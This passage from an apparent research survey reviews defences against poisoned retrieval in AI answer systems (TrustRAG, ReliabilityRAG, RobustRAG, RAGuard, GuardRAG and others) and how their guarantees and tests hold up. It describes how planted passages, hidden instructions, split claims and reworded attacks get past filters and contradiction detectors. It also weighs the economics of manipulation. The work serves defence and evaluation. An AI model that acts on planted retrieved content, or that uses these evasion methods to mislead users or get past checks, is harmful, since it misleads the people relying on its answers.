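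TrustRAG's effect on clean accuracy depended on the model. Mistral's rose from 61% to 65%, while Vicuna's fell from 67% to 51%. Tan and colleagues also point out that TrustRAG is less effective when the model has too little information of its own to detect a false passage, which is likely for a new product.

### Keeping the largest set that agrees

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) instead treats agreement as a sign of honesty. The system has the language model answer the question from each passage separately and drops passages that produce "I don't know". A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers. The system then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and the language model writes the final answer from that set.

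Ten passages require ten short answers and 45 comparisons between pairs. Finding the largest consistent set means checking 1,024 possible combinations, which takes a computer milliseconds. With 20 passages there are about a million combinations, which is still practical.

If two sets are equally large, the filter keeps the one containing the highest-ranked page. Suppose the first and fourth guides recommend April and the second and third recommend August. The filter keeps the April guides because they include the top result.

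The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, one of which contained a hidden instruction. The first three rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the last three give a language model's score out of 100 for short biographies.

| Task and defence | No attack | Top passage poisoned | Tenth passage poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, none | 67 | 31 | 41 |
| Natural Questions, RobustRAG | 60 | 58 | 59 |
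| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66 | 60 | 65 |
| Biographies, none | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 78 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG barely reduced accuracy here when there was no attack, because the model still read the full text of every passage the filter kept. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted false claims.

For larger sets, the method draws 20 samples of two pages each, favouring higher-ranked pages, and looks for the largest consistent set among the 20 resulting answers. With 50 pages, this version still did fairly well when 40% were poisoned, but the poisoned pages were all at the bottom of the ranking. With the default weights, those 20 pages together get less than 4% of the draws, so the system hardly ever reads them. The result is therefore better evidence for ignoring low-ranked pages than for comparing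 pages with each other.

Shen and colleagues also prove that if the contradiction detector never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the passages are poisoned, the filter keeps exactly the honest ones. The honest passages all agree, so they form a consistent set containing more than half of the total. A poisoned passage contradicts every honest one, so any consistent set that includes it contains only poisoned passages and is smaller.

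With an imperfect detector, the guarantee holds only if at most a fifth of the passages are poisoned and the detector's errors stay below certain limits. When two of ten passages are poisoned, the detector's rate of wrongly reporting a contradiction between two honest answers must be below about 6%. Even then, the theorem shows only that the risk of keeping a poisoned passage shrinks as the number of passages grows, and it gives no figure for ten passages.

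A manipulator can also try to make the detector fail by planting pages that don't contradict the honest ones. Shen and colleagues argue that a planted page has to diverge from honest answers to be worth planting, so the detector should notice it. That is reasonable for a wrong date, but a page that adds one more weedkiller to a list of good ones doesn't contradict the list. With only a fifth of the passages poisoned, InceptionRAG's split claims also got past this detector more than half the time, probably because neither half clearly contradicted the honest passages.

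### One answer per passage, then a count

In ReliabilityRAG, a poisoned passage that gets through the filter can still influence the whole answer. RobustRAG, from Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, limits this influence by never showing the model all the passages together:

1. The system separates the retrieved passages, by default into groups of one.
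2. The language model answers the question from each passage alone, or replies "I don't know".
3. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word in one answer doesn't increase its count.
4. The program discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
5. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage.

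Counting keywords lets the system treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as support for the same answer. But keyword counting loses too much information in longer texts, so Xiang and colleagues also built a version that combines the answers while the model is writing. For each new token, the model calculates a separate set of probabilities from each passage, and the system adds them up. No probability can exceed 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

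A simple vote shows how separate answers can produce a guarantee. Suppose that seven of ten passages give the right answer and the other three give "I don't know". A manipulator replaces m of the seven with planted passages. The right answer then has 7 − m votes and the false one has m, so the right answer wins if

7 − m > m

The right answer wins the vote as long as m, the number of its seven supporting passages that the manipulator replaces, is at most 3. The wording of the planted passages makes no difference, because each passage gets one vote however persuasive it is. But if the other three passages had already supported the manipulator's answer, the condition would be 7 − m > 3 + m, and the right answer would win only if the manipulator replaced at most one passage.

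### From a vote to a certificate

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG's certificate is close to this vote. Xiang and colleagues mainly consider a manipulator who adds m pages, which push the m lowest-ranked honest pages out of the retrieved set. For the certificate to hold, the leading answer among the remaining honest pages must beat the runner-up by more than m votes.

Written answers have no fixed list of options, so the certificate has to cover every set of keywords a manipulator could produce. Keywords that meet the threshold without the manipulator's help always survive, and those more than m short of it never do. The manipulator can decide whether the ones in between survive. A program tries every combination of these in-between keywords, has the model answer from each resulting set, and records the worst answer. If that answer is correct, the question counts as certified.

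Calculating the certificate requires honest passages and the correct answer, so it can be used to rate a system on a test set. Someone using a live system can't use it to check whether a particular answer is safe.

The table shows the share of correct answers for the keyword version with Mistral-7B and ten passages, at most one of them poisoned. Each column covers 100 questions.

| Condition | Recent news | Natural Questions |
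|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71% | 61% |
| Hidden instruction | 72% | 62% |
| Planted false claim | 72% | 64% |
| Guaranteed against any added page | 38% | 26% |
| Guaranteed against any altered page | 28% | 20% |

The known attacks barely reduced accuracy, but the guarantee covers only about half as many questions as the system answered correctly. Either much stronger attacks are possible or the guarantee is too cautious, and testing known attacks can't show which.

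The guarantee is weaker against altered pages because a manipulator can alter the most useful honest page instead of pushing out the lowest-ranked one. This weaker guarantee is more relevant for a site such as Reddit, where someone can add a comment to a thread that already ranks well.

Multiple-choice questions were easier to protect. Xiang and colleagues could certify 71% of them against one added page and more than half against three.

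The defence's effect on accuracy when there was no attack varied by task. On recent news, the keyword version did slightly better than Mistral with no defence (71% against 69%), while the version that combines probabilities lost seven percentage points. Putting three passages in each group recovered that loss but weakened the guarantee. On biographies, the keyword version's score fell from 78 to 65 out of 100.

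Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system. Kim and colleagues measured about 10 seconds per question for RobustRAG and 0.8 seconds for RAGDefender. But RAGDefender's time barely changed when a different model wrote the answer, which suggests that the 0.8 seconds doesn't include writing the answer.

Tan and colleagues' own method, PRA-RAG, is also "provably robust". It forms every possible group of three from eight passages and picks a group whose vector is close to those of more than half of the other groups. The proof limits how far planted passages can move the resulting vector, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A guide that recommends April and one that recommends August can have almost the same vector, so the system could still give the wrong month even if the vector barely moves.

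The proof also requires that more than half of the groups contain no poisoned passage. With one poisoned passage in eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, but with two, only 20 are. PRA-RAG still did well in static tests, where no attack succeeded more than 9% of the time.

### Sources that change over time

The defences described so far compare only the pages retrieved for the current question. *RADAR*, which Chen, Lyu and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, also uses what the system found earlier. It represents the passages as a network and decides which to keep by finding a minimum cut, which splits the network in two by removing the links with the lowest total weight. A "memory node" represents the earlier findings, and RADAR updates it as new evidence arrives, which takes less storage than keeping every old page.

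Memory makes a sudden wave of planted pages less effective, but it can also delay true updates. Suppose a system is 90% sure of a company's phone number, or odds of 9 to 1, and a page giving a new number is three times as likely to appear if the number has really changed. One such page lowers the odds to 3 to 1, a second makes them even, and a third makes the new number more likely than the old one. The calculation is the same whether the company or a scammer published the pages.

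Chen and colleagues built a benchmark with changing sources and report that RADAR did better than existing defences against both one-time and evolving attacks. A patient manipulator might still shift the system's belief gradually. In a data void, the system may have no earlier belief to weigh against the first planted page.

### When planted pages outnumber honest ones

RobustRAG's guarantee no longer holds when five of ten passages are poisoned. In practice it can fail with fewer, because only honest passages that answer the question count as votes. Kim and colleagues ran tests on MS MARCO with equal numbers of poisoned and honest passages and GPT-4o writing the answers. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time against RobustRAG and 2% against RAGDefender. Only one honest passage in each set contained the answer, so the poisoned passages could easily outvote it.

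RAGDefender can work even when most passages are poisoned, because it treats similarity between passages as suspicious, but it becomes less effective as the poisoned share grows. On HotpotQA with a small Llama model, the attack success rate rose from 8% with equal numbers of poisoned and clean passages to 82% when poisoned passages outnumbered clean ones by 100 to one. Kim and colleagues argue that ordinary monitoring would probably detect an attack that large.

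A manipulator may need only six pages to win a majority vote among ten search results. For example, if a search on an obscure subject returned most of the 13 posts that Liu and colleagues bought, those posts would form a majority.

Votes are good evidence only if the sources are independent. Three gardeners who test weedkillers separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, but three copies of a false review all repeat its errors. RobustRAG would still count the copies as three votes, and ReliabilityRAG would treat them as a consistent set of three. Removing exact duplicates doesn't help if the copies are reworded.

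RAGDefender can catch reworded copies, but honest pages also copy each other, for example when many news sites publish the same agency report. A fairer system would give each original source one vote. But the text alone often can't show which pages share a source, and the Pravda network's sites were designed to look independent.

### One honest page, or facts on separate pages

Suppose a search returns one honest page with the right answer, one planted page with a false answer, and eight pages with no answer. RobustRAG ignores the eight and lowers its keyword threshold because so few answers are left. It then keeps the keywords from both pages, and the model has to choose between them. ReliabilityRAG keeps the higher-ranked page because the two answers contradict each other. If the manipulator plants a second page, it keeps the planted pages wherever they rank.

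A system could refuse to answer unless several pages agree, but it would then reject correct information that appears only on a company's own website. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, requiring four pages to agree harmed honest brands in a similar way.

Questions that combine facts cause a similar problem even when there are plenty of honest pages. One of Kim and colleagues' examples asks which university the director of *The Dark Knight* attended. One page names Christopher Nolan as the director, and another says he studied at University College London. Neither page answers the question alone, so a system that reads them separately may reply "I don't know" both times. A planted page that states a complete false answer could then win with a single vote.

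The effect on accuracy depends on the model. On HotpotQA, Tan and colleagues found that RobustRAG slightly raised Mistral's accuracy in the absence of an attack, from 55% to 57%, but lowered Vicuna's from 55% to 44%. Even with Mistral, attacks succeeded 24% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 9% on Natural Questions.

Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into parts. The system would first find the director and then search for that person's university, with a separate vote each time. This would restore the honest votes, but it would also give a manipulator two votes to attack, and if the first vote picked the wrong director, the second search would be about the wrong person.

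### What the search engine still has to do

RobustRAG's guarantee holds even if a manipulator knows the whole method, because it covers any text a planted page could contain. But it applies only to certified questions, and only up to the stated number of planted pages. ReliabilityRAG's guarantee depends on a contradiction detector, which a manipulator could study and try to fool. RAGDefender and TrustRAG have no comparable guarantee.

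The search engine has to keep the number of planted pages below the limit. Xiang and colleagues assume that a manipulator can't take over most of the top results, and they recommend adding defences at the retrieval stage against anyone who can. They don't rely on the order of the results, because manipulators can influence it. Shen and colleagues do use the order, arguing that search engines have spent more than two decades making the top positions hard to reach. That argument is weaker for comments on a popular Reddit thread than for new websites, because the thread may already rank near the top.

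The search engine also has to return enough honest pages. When Xiang and colleagues increased the number of retrieved passages from two to 20, clean and certified accuracy improved, though the gains were smaller beyond ten because lower-ranked pages added less useful information. A search about when to treat weeds may well return seven independent guides that agree, but the only pages about a new brand of weedkiller may come from its seller.

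## How should a filter's durability be tested?

A static test measures how well a filter recognises an existing attack. It is weak evidence of how well the filter will stop an informed attacker, who can remove the feature the filter recognises if the attack works without it.

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested a filtering rule against PoisonedRAG, whose code puts a copy of the target question at the start of every planted passage. On Natural Questions, the rule, which only looked for the question's words, caught every poisoned passage and wrongly removed 2.5% of the honest ones. Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the copied question and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the passages, but the rule missed 88% of the poisoned passages it checked.

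A more complex filter can depend on the same feature as this crude rule without its designers noticing. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used passages that contained the question, and five others used passages with a telltale length or repeated text. More broadly, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in October 2025 that informed attackers got past most of 12 published defences for language models.

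### What a sound test specifies

A test should state whether the attacker knows which filter is in use, how it works and what its threshold is. Security researchers often assume the attacker knows all of this, because designs leak and a defence that depends on secrecy fails once its design is known.

Tests can also differ in how much feedback the attacker gets. After an attempt, an attacker may learn nothing, whether the passage reached the model, or the filter's exact score. Kumar and Sahaym let a simulated attacker check whether a passage had got through, up to 500 times per passage. About 98% of the resulting passages got past a filter they had built for the study. Manipulators can also probe a live answer system, though more slowly.

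The number of attempts is part of the attacker's budget, along with money, accounts and computing time. Choudhary and colleagues allowed up to five hours of computing per question against the Attention-Variance Filter. A filter may look durable only because the simulated attack ended early, but a simulated attacker with unlimited resources may not resemble any real one. Reporting the attacker's success after one, ten and a hundred attempts would be more useful.

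The test should also vary how many passages the attacker may plant. More is not always better for the attacker, as the design of GuardRAG shows. This filter, from Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by similarity. It gives each group the score

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) × compactness

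and removes the group with the highest score, but only considers groups of at least three. Five similar planted passages make an obvious target. A single one can't form a group of three by itself, and CorruptRAG needs only one passage to work. Jiao and colleagues did not test CorruptRAG.

The share of poisoned passages that a filter misses can exaggerate the danger if the retriever returns few poisoned passages. In one of Kumar and Sahaym's tests on medical documents, their filter missed every altered passage that the retriever returned. But the retriever returned only 18% of the altered passages, because the alterations had made them a poor match.

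Finally, the test has to measure harm to honest answers. Dahal and Xiong recommend answering each question four times, with and without poisoned passages and with and without the defence. Testers can then subtract the false answers a defence introduces from those it prevents. One defence they tested was an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one poisoned passage per question, the model endorsed the false answer on 35% of HotpotQA questions without the instruction and 61% with it.

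### Which recent filters faced an informed attacker?

Two systems share the name RAGuard. The 2025 system, described in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, scores the perplexity of each half of a passage and rejects passages that match the question unusually well. The 2026 system, described in *RAGuard*, leaves out each retrieved passage in turn, then removes the one whose absence most changes the answer or raises the model's confidence. It also trains the retriever to rank false passages lower.

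The table compares their tests with those of GuardRAG. The 2025 RAGuard results are the shares of poisoned passages that the filter missed, while the others are attack success rates, so the two can't be compared directly.

| Test | Did the attacker know the filter? | Feedback from the filter | Planted passages per question | Result with the filter | Honest material lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
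| 2025 RAGuard, original attack | No | None | 5 | 3–8% missed | 2–10% of passages |
| 2025 RAGuard, reworded by GPT-4 | In principle | None | 5 | 4–8% missed | 3–10% of passages |
| 2025 RAGuard, reworded by people | In principle | None | 5 | 1–2% missed | 4–9% of passages |
| 2026 RAGuard | No | None | At most 1 | 0% success | Right document in the top five for 27% of questions, down from 32%, in the worst case |
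| GuardRAG, main test | No | None | 5 | 0.8–8% success | 3–10% of passages |
| GuardRAG, informed attacker | Yes | Yes | 5, chosen from 15 drafts | 23% success | Not reported |

The 2025 paper calls its rewording tests "adaptive" and says that knowledge of the filter guided them. But the printed instruction to GPT-4 contains only the question, the desired answer and a request for text that would produce that answer. The people who rewrote passages were supposed to make them look like honest text. This is closer to adaptation, but the paper doesn't describe anyone checking a rewrite against the filter and trying again.

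The results also suggest that the human rewrites were variations on the original passages rather than adaptations to the filter. In all five collections, the filter caught a larger share of the rewrites than of the originals. An attacker who could see this would have gone back to the originals, so a properly adaptive attack should never do worse than the static one.

Kumar and Sahaym's deletion of the copied question is a better test of this filter because it targets something the filter measures. They had to rebuild the 2025 RAGuard from its description, and the share of poisoned passages that their version missed rose from 19% before the deletion to 76% after it. The original paper reported missing only 4% before any such change, and their test used only 40 questions and about 24,000 documents, so the exact figures may not apply to the original system. But a fourfold increase from such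 a simple change is strong evidence that the filter isn't durable.

The 0% attack success rate in the 2026 RAGuard paper is weaker evidence than it looks. The attack used honest passages that a language model had rewritten to include errors, and it succeeded on only 3–10% of questions even with no defence. Each condition had 33 to 190 questions that could be attacked. If an attack fails on all 33 questions, its true success rate could still be as high as about 9%.

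The paper lists testing against PoisonedRAG among its most important next steps. The filter will probably do poorly on that test if it still removes only one passage, because PoisonedRAG normally plants five, and deleting one leaves four supporting the same false answer. The paper acknowledges this weakness. Its code includes a possible remedy that removes several passages one after another, but the paper reports no results for this method.

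The attack success rates of 0.8–8% against GuardRAG also come from an attacker who knew nothing about the filter. Each rate is an average over six language models for one of three collections, using the original PoisonedRAG passages. The highest rate for a single model was 20%.

Jiao and colleagues separately tested GuardRAG against an informed attacker, who used feedback from the filter to choose passages that were less alike. This attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 6% in the main test with the same collection and language model. Without the filter, the informed attack succeeded 77% of the time, so GuardRAG still helped a great deal. But the attacker chose from only 15 drafts, and a more patient one might do better.

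In another test, Jiao and colleagues split the five planted passages into groups of three and two, and the attack succeeded only 6% of the time. But GuardRAG apparently still treated nearly all the passages as one group. It removes only one group, so if it had detected two, it could have removed at most three of the five passages, or 60%, and it removed 99%. The test therefore provides little evidence of how GuardRAG handles separate groups. An adaptive test should check that the attack has changed the feature it was meant to change.

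An attacker can also use general knowledge of filters without feedback. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the 2025 RAGuard and seven other defences against sets of planted passages that varied in style. One passage in each set cast doubt on the evidence for the right answer. The attacker never saw a filter's decisions or the model's answers, but the attack matched or beat earlier ones in most set-ups. Its gains were largest against defences that group similar passages or look for contradictions.

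### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

Comparing percentages from different papers can be misleading because the collections and language models differ. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions. Seven of the attacks were designed to produce a particular false answer, and the other six to make the system refuse to answer. The table shows success rates for three of the false-answer attacks on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers.

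| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 94% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 94% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 83% | 93% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 28% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 3% |

PoisonedRAG succeeded on 97% of Natural Questions items in its original paper, but on 62% in tests by Zhang and colleagues, who think the different language model is the likely reason. The same attack can therefore look much weaker even with no filter in place.

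The amount of correct text also made a large difference. In the original collection, most searches returned only one passage with the correct answer. When Zhang and colleagues added more correct passages in two stages, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% and then 3%, and CorruptRAG's fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%. Adding correct text worked as well as the best filter against PoisonedRAG, but less well against CorruptRAG. Unless a test reports how much correct text the system had, readers can't tell whether attacks failed because of the filter or because correct text was plentiful.

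The benchmark can rule out weak defences, but it can't show that a strong one will last. Zhang and colleagues list what each attacker knows about the document store, the retriever, the language model and the target questions, but not what it knows about the defence. The attack success rates of 3–5% against TrustRAG therefore come from attackers who made no attempt to get past it.

### How many honest pages does a filter remove?

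Suppose that 100 pages in a collection of 100,000 are poisoned. A filter catches 95% of poisoned pages and has a false positive rate of 2%. It removes

0.95 × 100 = 95 poisoned pages

0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 honest pages

Only 95 of the 2,093 removed pages, about one in 22, are poisoned. At two minutes per page, a person would need about 70 hours to check all the removed pages.

The same filter would look excellent in a laboratory test with 100 poisoned and 100 honest pages. It would remove 95 poisoned pages and two honest ones, so about 98% of its removals would be correct. In general, if a share b of pages is poisoned, and the filter catches a share c of them and wrongly removes a share f of honest pages, then

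share of removals that are correct = cb / [cb + f(1 − b)]

The false positive rate would have to be below 0.1% for half of the removals in the larger collection to be correct. A test with 100 questions and five honest passages per question has only 500 honest passages, too few to measure such a low rate. Kumar and Sahaym found that 12 of their 21 evaluations reported no false positive rate at the setting the filter would use.

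Running the filter after retrieval doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because manipulators target only some questions. If each answer uses ten honest passages and the filter's errors are independent, 18% of answers lose at least one of them. Losing one may do no harm when the other nine contain the same facts, but it could be serious when only one page has the answer.

In practice, the errors may cluster. When Jiao and colleagues gave GuardRAG sets of honest passages that paraphrased each other, it removed 36% of them, and correct answers fell from 90% to 72%. In another test, the question was which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania. GuardRAG removed all five poisoned passages but also four honest ones that supported the right answer, leaving only an apartment listing. The model still answered correctly, presumably from memory, so counting only correct answers would not have revealed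 that honest passages were removed.

A filter can also have a high detection rate and still make the system unusable. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's published filtering code on the original PoisonedRAG passages, with five retrieved passages per question. It removed 99% of the poisoned passages, but for 84 of 100 questions it left no passages for the model to use. Almost all the retrieved passages were poisoned, so the experiment was a weak test of whether the filter could tell poisoned passages from clean ones.

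A filter can have a high AUROC, which measures how well it ranks poisoned passages above honest ones, and still miss most poisoned passages at the threshold in use. In one test, Kumar and Sahaym lengthened poisoned medical passages to match honest documents. Their own filter still had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages at its existing threshold. With a threshold that removed 5% of honest passages, it would have missed 32%. A company that checked only the AUROC might not notice that its filter had almost stopped working.

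### What laboratory tests leave out

In most laboratory tests, researchers put poisoned text straight into a document store. Even the Cornell researchers, who used real searches, added their text to the results by software. On the live web, a page has to stay online and rank well before a filter ever sees it. The chance that one attempt succeeds is

Pr[stays online] × Pr[search returns it] × Pr[passes the filter] × Pr[changes the answer]

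where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, one attempt succeeds 4% of the time. A laboratory test that begins at the filter would report 20%.

Laboratory tests can also make manipulation look harder than it is, because a real manipulator can keep trying. If 25 attempts are independent and each has a 4% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. Real attempts won't be fully independent, though, because a moderator who finds one post may delete the rest, and a manipulator who sees which post got through can copy it.

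Delays can hinder or help a manipulator. If a crawler takes a week to find each new page, 25 attempts made one after another take almost half a year, and the company can retrain its filter in the meantime. The manipulator could publish all 25 pages at once, but they would then be easier to recognise as a campaign. Slow moderation helps the manipulator, because an answer system may read a post before moderators delete it.

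These steps also affect each other. Changing a page to pass a filter may make it look odd to a moderator or rank lower, as happened with the medical passages that the retriever mostly failed to return. Multiplying a ranking figure from one study by a filtering figure from another would miss this, so a researcher would have to follow the same pages through every step.

### A live study that misleads nobody

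An AI company could enable such a study without exposing its users to false claims. Researchers would publish pages about invented, harmless subjects, such as a fictional board game, and avoid health, money, politics and real people or businesses. The company would crawl and rank these pages normally but show them only to the researchers' accounts. On their own sites, the researchers could use standard crawler notices to ask other companies not to crawl the pages.

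Some pages would have to go on moderated forums so that the study could test the effect of moderation. Each forum's operators and moderators should agree in advance and be paid for the extra work. They should know which months the study covers, but not which posts belong to it. One person at each forum would hold a full list of the posts so that they could remove them immediately if something went wrong. An independent ethics board should approve the plan, including the conditions for stopping early.

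The researchers could randomly divide 160 invented subjects into two groups of 80. Writers for the first group would know nothing about the filter and would publish once. Writers for the second would know how it works, see the answers and revise their pages every week for three months. The company would answer each test question twice, once with the filter on and once with it off. Comparing the two answers would show the filter's effect, and comparing that effect between the groups would show how much of it an informed, persistent writer can undo. With groups of this size, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 40%.

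For every page, the company and the forums would record when it appeared, when a moderator deleted it, when the crawler found it, where it ranked, whether it passed the filter and whether the answer repeated its claim. Outside researchers usually see only whether the answer repeated the claim. After three months, the company and the forums would delete the pages and keep asking the questions until no answer repeated the claims. They would continue after the deletion because Doubao kept citing posts that Liu and colleagues had deleted.

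To measure how often the filter removes honest pages, the company could run it on a large sample of ordinary searches and record what it would have removed, without changing anyone's answer. Reviewers would then judge a mix of pages the filter would have removed and kept, without knowing which were which. This would give a false positive rate for real pages at a realistic base rate, which no small laboratory collection can provide.

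A serious drawback of invented subjects is that they are all data voids. The researchers could add a second set of pages containing true but little-known details about popular subjects, such as the root depth of a common lawn weed. These pages would show how often new text outranks established competitors, without misleading readers. They couldn't test whether a filter recognises false claims, so the researchers would still need simulations to test false claims about popular subjects.

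## When does filtering make manipulation unprofitable?

A filter can discourage a seller without catching every poisoned page, as long as planting pages costs more than it earns. The manipulator's profit from one campaign is roughly

profit = daily gain × days before removal − cost of placement

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller of weedkiller pays $200 for forum posts that bring in $50 a day. If moderators take ten days to remove the posts, the seller earns 10 × $50 − $200 = $300. If they take three days, the seller loses $50. The campaign breaks even at four days, so cutting the removal time from ten days to five would shrink the profit to $50 but give the seller no reason to stop.

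Suppose the seller could also set up a fake review site that costs $400, brings in the same $50 a day and lasts 30 days. The site makes a $1,100 profit, so a seller who loses the forum posts can move there and make more than before. But the site was already worth running, so a seller who wasn't using it perhaps didn't know about it or didn't have $400 to risk. A well-informed seller would probably have run both, and if the earnings simply add up, faster moderation would cut the total profit from $1,400 to $1,100 without any visible displacement.

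Some placements cost far less. Liu and colleagues bought 13 posts for $14, which a manipulator earning $50 a day would recover in under seven hours. Few moderators are likely to remove posts that fast, so a filter would have to keep them out of answers from the start. If the filter lets through a share p of campaigns, and each of those earns $50 a day for ten days, the average profit per attempt is $500 × p minus the cost. The filter would therefore have to block more than 60% of attempts to make a $200 campaign unprofitable, and about 97% for a $14 campaign.

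### A spammer who weighs the cost of each word

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) built this kind of calculation into a spam filter by treating filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier moves first by training a naive Bayes filter on undisguised spam. Adversary then finds the lowest-cost changes that would get each message past that filter, and makes them only if they cost less than the message is worth. Finally, Classifier switches to a filter that accounts for those changes.

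In one test, a spammer gained 20 units for each message that got through and lost one for each word added. The collection held 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer changed anything and all 481 afterwards. A new filter that accounted for the spammer's changes missed only 93. For each message, it calculated which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into that one, and counted their probabilities as evidence of spam. It also blocked no legitimate messages, compared with two for the ordinary filter, because it was built on the assumption that a spammer would disguise any message that was easy to disguise.

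Dalvi and colleagues assumed each side knew the other's costs and payoffs. They also assumed the spammer was still trying to beat the old filter, so the figure of 93 applies to a spammer who hasn't noticed the update.

When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter and the spammer never settled on fixed strategies. The filter stopped counting the words the spammer was adding as evidence that a message was legitimate, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then began counting them as evidence of legitimacy again, and the spammer went back to using them. An AI company that retrains its filter only on the latest attacks could get stuck in the same cycle. Keeping older attacks in the training data might prevent this, but Dalvi and colleagues did not test it.

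### A bar set above the real standard

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can then change some of the features the rule uses, at a cost. Acceptance scores 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant will turn a rejection into an acceptance whenever the cost is below 2. Jury wants its decisions to match what people were like before they changed anything.

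Jury can make manipulation unprofitable for unqualified people by setting the bar high enough that reaching it isn't worth the effort. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), people with a score of 50 or more are qualified, but Jury sets the bar at 52. Suppose acceptance is worth the effort of adding up to two points, but no more. Someone with 50 will raise their score to 52, while someone with 49 would need three points, so they won't try and Jury will reject them. Every decision is correct, but people with 50 or 51 have to raise their scores to get a result they already deserved.

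Hardt and colleagues proved that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule if the cost of moving from x to y has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Here the cost depends on a value for the starting point and a value for the end point, as when a family with 50 books buys enough to own 100. For costs in general, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always works.

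The theory requires Jury to know these costs. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) points out that a real decision-maker may not know them and that they can differ from person to person. Nobody can then calculate the best rule in advance. This is a serious problem for AI answer systems, because a bar high enough to stop a GEO company with hundreds of old accounts could also exclude an honest gardener who has just started a blog.

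### Publishers who copy the winner

Manipulators compete with other publishers as well as with the platform. *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) models several publishers competing for the top position in one search. In each round, they all publish at once, see the ranking and revise their pages. The ranking rule stays fixed and is hidden from the publishers. A publisher earns 1 for each round in first place, minus a tiny amount for editing.

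Raifer and colleagues proved that this game has an equilibrium, a state in which no publisher has a reason to change strategy alone. Because publishers don't know the ranking rule, each one tries to minimise how much it could regret its choice if it later learned the rule. The winner leaves its page unchanged, and the losers make their pages more like the winner's.

They then ran the competition with 52 students, who wrote short texts for 31 searches over eight rounds and earned course credit for high rankings. The losers' texts did gradually come to resemble those of earlier winners. A program that tracked these changes, without using the ranking rule, correctly labelled 88% of the losers' next texts as winning or losing, compared with the 75% it would have got right by labelling them all as losing.

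The proof assumes that a page ranks better the closer it gets to a single ideal, which isn't true of most modern ranking systems, including the one the students faced. The assumption that editing costs almost nothing matters more here, because losing publishers then have little reason to stop trying. That assumption fits a company rewriting its own website better than one paying for posts on moderated forums.

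In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) replaced the students with language models and ran 30 rounds. The models also copied winners, and their texts became more alike than the students' had. When Gemma 2, a small Google model, wrote all five texts for each search, only about half still differed from each other by the end. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports the same copying in competitions between people and language models. Filters that compare pages have more trouble recognising a manipulator's campaign when honest publishers imitate each other like this.

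In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on the results of simulated ranking competitions, which made them much better competitors. The best model won 60% of rounds against untrained rivals, compared with the 20% expected by chance. A version that had learned the ranking system's preferences but had not practised against rivals won 29%.

*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) applied a similar idea to citations in AI answers. Its system chose a combination of rewriting strategies based on the competing pages. It beat 15 single strategies and two agent-based methods, including in tests where competitors also optimised their pages.

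Publishers competing for citations may never stop editing their pages. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models publishers who keep making any edit that improves their position. This could go on forever if the system credited only the source closest to its answer, or if it retrieved a few top pages before writing, as most AI answer systems do. But in simulations, some designs that let the editing settle were worse for users and publishers overall.

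### Rewarding facts as well as punishing tricks

A penalty gives publishers a reason to hide manipulation but not to write anything useful. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) models a repeated game in which a publisher sees the platform's latest defence and rewrites its pages to attract citations. The platform then compares the old and new versions and updates its defence. In this model, the best penalty gets weaker as the signs of manipulation become more common on good pages, because punishing those signs also suppresses useful information.

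Xu and colleagues simulated five rounds of shopping questions. Over those rounds, warnings to the answering model lost most of their effect, while the publisher's pages accumulated unsupported claims. The researchers also tested removing suspicious pages, as well as their own system, which ranks suspicious pages lower but gives credit for making facts from the earlier version more prominent.

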